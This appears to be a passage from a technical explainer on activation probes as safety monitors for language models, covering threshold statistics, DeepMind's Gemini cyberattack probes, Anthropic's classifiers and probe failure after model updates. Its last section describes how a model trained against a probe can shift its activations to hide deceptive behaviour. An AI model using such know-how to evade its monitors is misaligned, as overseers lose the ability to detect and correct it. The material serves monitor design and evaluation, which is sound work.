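This is the same calculation as for the number of contexts in a transfer test. With δ = 5%, it gives:

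| Maximum false positive rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These are minimums, and a threshold set at the highest harmless score may miss many positives. Gao had 69 harmless examples for setting a threshold to detect high-stakes conversations. A monitor that combined activations with the text had an AUROC of 0.957, but it detected only 64% of the positives at a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate. The actual rate was 0.7%, so the threshold was stricter than necessary because the sample was small. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.01% to within about 10% takes around 100 false positives, and therefore about a million harmless examples.

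Ordinary traffic can supply that many, since nearly all of it is harmless. But in the example with a million conversations, a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag about 190 conversations, 90 of them harmful. Someone has to read the flagged conversations to separate the harmful ones from the false positives. Otherwise, the false positive rate will look almost twice as high as it is.

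### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's input. The team trained most of them only on short inputs, then tested them in several new contexts, including inputs averaging over 900,000 tokens and conversations whose harmful purpose emerges over several turns.

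They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The first weight is high because ordinary prompts are common, and the last is low because an occasional false alarm on a security question does little harm.

The choice of weights makes a large difference. When the team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, their preferred design missed 17% of short attacks and had a false positive rate of 0.2% on ordinary short prompts. Raising the weight to 5 reduced the missed attacks to 9% but increased the false positive rate to 0.7%.

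### Why averaging fails on long inputs

A short harmful request can be surrounded by harmless text, such as a large codebase. Suppose a probe flags an input as harmful when the average score of its tokens is positive, and each of the request's 50 tokens scores 10 while every other token scores −1. With 50 other tokens, the average is 4.5, so the probe flags the input. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request.

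An *attention probe* replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

score = Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and aⱼ is a learned measure of its relevance. If aⱼ is 7 for the request's tokens and 0 for the others, each request token gets about 1,100 times the weight of any other token. The short input then scores almost 10, but the long one still scores about −0.4, because the combined weight of its 900,000 other tokens exceeds that of the 50 request tokens.

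Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution. The team's *MultiMax* probes do this separately for several learned scores and add up the results. But a single misleading token can then cause a false alarm, so false alarms become more likely as inputs get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, the probe flags about 1% of harmless inputs with 10,000 tokens and about 59% of those with 900,000.

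The team's preferred design takes the weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so one odd token matters less and distant text cannot dilute the request. The team also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. It found a variant of MultiMax by itself.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Weighted error over all tests |
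|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt, no probe | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The differences among the best designs are too small to rank them. The test included only 812 long harmless inputs, so even the attention probe's false-alarm rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.37%, or 3,700 false alarms per million such inputs.

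### What varied training data adds

The effect of training data is clearest in the attention probe. Adding long inputs to its training data, without changing its design, reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%. But training cost 22 times as much, and a single long input can produce a million activations, which limits how many long inputs fit in the processors' memory at once. The new designs nearly matched this result when trained only on short inputs.

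No probe design solved the problem of conversations with many turns. The preferred probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. One reason may be that the training data included only 41 such attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work across contexts. None of the methods reliably withstood deliberate attempts to evade detection.

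These findings informed probes that Google has put into service in Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets rather than live use.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A probe takes almost no extra compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a prompted language model. A two-stage monitor therefore runs the probe on every case and the language model on only some of them.

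Their version uses the probe's result when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sends the cases in between to a prompted Gemini model. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when only a small share of cases was sent to Gemini, which the paper gives as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most of these combinations, so the saving in cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

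A second monitor can also reduce false alarms when positives are rare. In the example with a million conversations and a false positive rate of 1%, the probe flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones. Suppose a second monitor checks these and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% of alarms are right instead of 0.9%. But the second monitor can't recover the ten harmful conversations that the probe missed. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. If they tend to wrongly flag the same conversations, there will be more false alarms.

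Anthropic uses a similar design to detect requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

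The team ran this system on live traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

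The 0.05% includes any harmful queries in the traffic, so the false positive rate is no higher than that. In a separate test, the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers. This may explain why the probe and a classifier worked better together than either did alone.

### A routine for a probe in service

1. **Choose the threshold on data from the context of use.** *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a text classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one collection, MMLU, but 26% of those in a more difficult one, GPQA. A threshold that suits a general chatbot could therefore make a chemistry assistant unusable.
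2. **Review a random sample of the conversations that the probe did not flag.** If reviewers see only flagged conversations, they learn how many alarms are false but not how many harmful conversations the probe misses.
3. **Rerun the known-answer cases after every change to the model.** This includes changes to the system prompt or the format of its input, which can also change the activations.
4. **Refit the probe if it fails these cases.** Then choose a new threshold and repeat the tests in new contexts, because the refitted probe may have learned a different alias.

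When positives are rare, random review can reveal only large failures. In the example with a million conversations, the 989,911 that the probe did not flag include ten harmful ones. A random sample of 1,000 of these has about a 1% chance of containing a harmful one. Even if 3,000 sampled conversations were all harmless, there could still be about 1,000 missed cases.

Reviewers can learn more by sampling heavily just below the threshold. If they read one in 10 conversations there and one in 1,000 at lower scores, each harmful conversation they find counts as 10 or 1,000, respectively, in the estimate of missed cases. They still need the lower-scoring sample because a new kind of misuse may get a very low score.

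### Why changing the model can invalidate a probe

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model. Further training can change the direction in which the model represents a concept. If this direction turns 60 degrees away from the probe's, the concept affects the score half as much, since cos 60° = 0.5. Other features may also start to affect the score.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes for four concepts on updated versions of two small open models. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision, which reduces the resources needed to run it, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning. Performance fell most for probes for personal information and least for probes that separated unsafe requests from harmless ones resembling them. Refitting the probes to the new activations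 recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present.

A probe's threshold can stop working even when its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts would flag 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the underlying model with a related release. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in each of the 18 main comparisons.

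Rescoring stored harmless prompts after an update is a better check and needs no new labels. In one set of tests, Shire and Kim estimated the new false positive rate from the average and spread of these scores. This caught 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. Choosing a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the rate back to 1% in all nine cases where they report the result. But the tester also needs harmful prompts to measure how many the probe now misses.

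If the ranking itself has got worse, the builder can refit the probe, or learn a map from the new model's activations to the old one's by running the same unlabelled texts through both. Duan reports that such a map repaired all 111 probes that needed it, though a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC. Shire and Kim found that the old threshold was often still wrong after such a repair, so the builder should also set a new one.

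### Training a model against its probe

A developer could also use the probe in training, by rewarding the model for replies that the probe scores as harmless. The model can earn this reward by behaving better, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the bad behaviour. Both lower the probe's score, so after this training a low score is weaker evidence that the model behaves well.

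Suppose 95% of honest replies and 10% of deceptive ones get a low score. A low score then divides the odds of deception by 9.5. If training against the probe raises the share of deceptive replies with a low score to 95%, a low score no longer changes those odds, even if the model deceives as often as before.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes this effect with a frozen linear probe. During training, the model's activations moved across the probe's fixed boundary. When the probe was instead updated or refitted during training, its direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees, so the original probe would have become unreliable.

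Refitting the probe during training can help it keep up with changes in the model. In one example with a continuously updated probe, the model answered a request with a harmless dessert recipe, so its behaviour had changed as well as its activations. But refitting requires labels for the model's current behaviour, and those labels are uncertain for deceptive intent. A developer who wants to use a probe as evidence about deceptive intent should therefore keep it out of training and avoid using its score to choose between versions of the model, since that also favours versions the probe fails to read.
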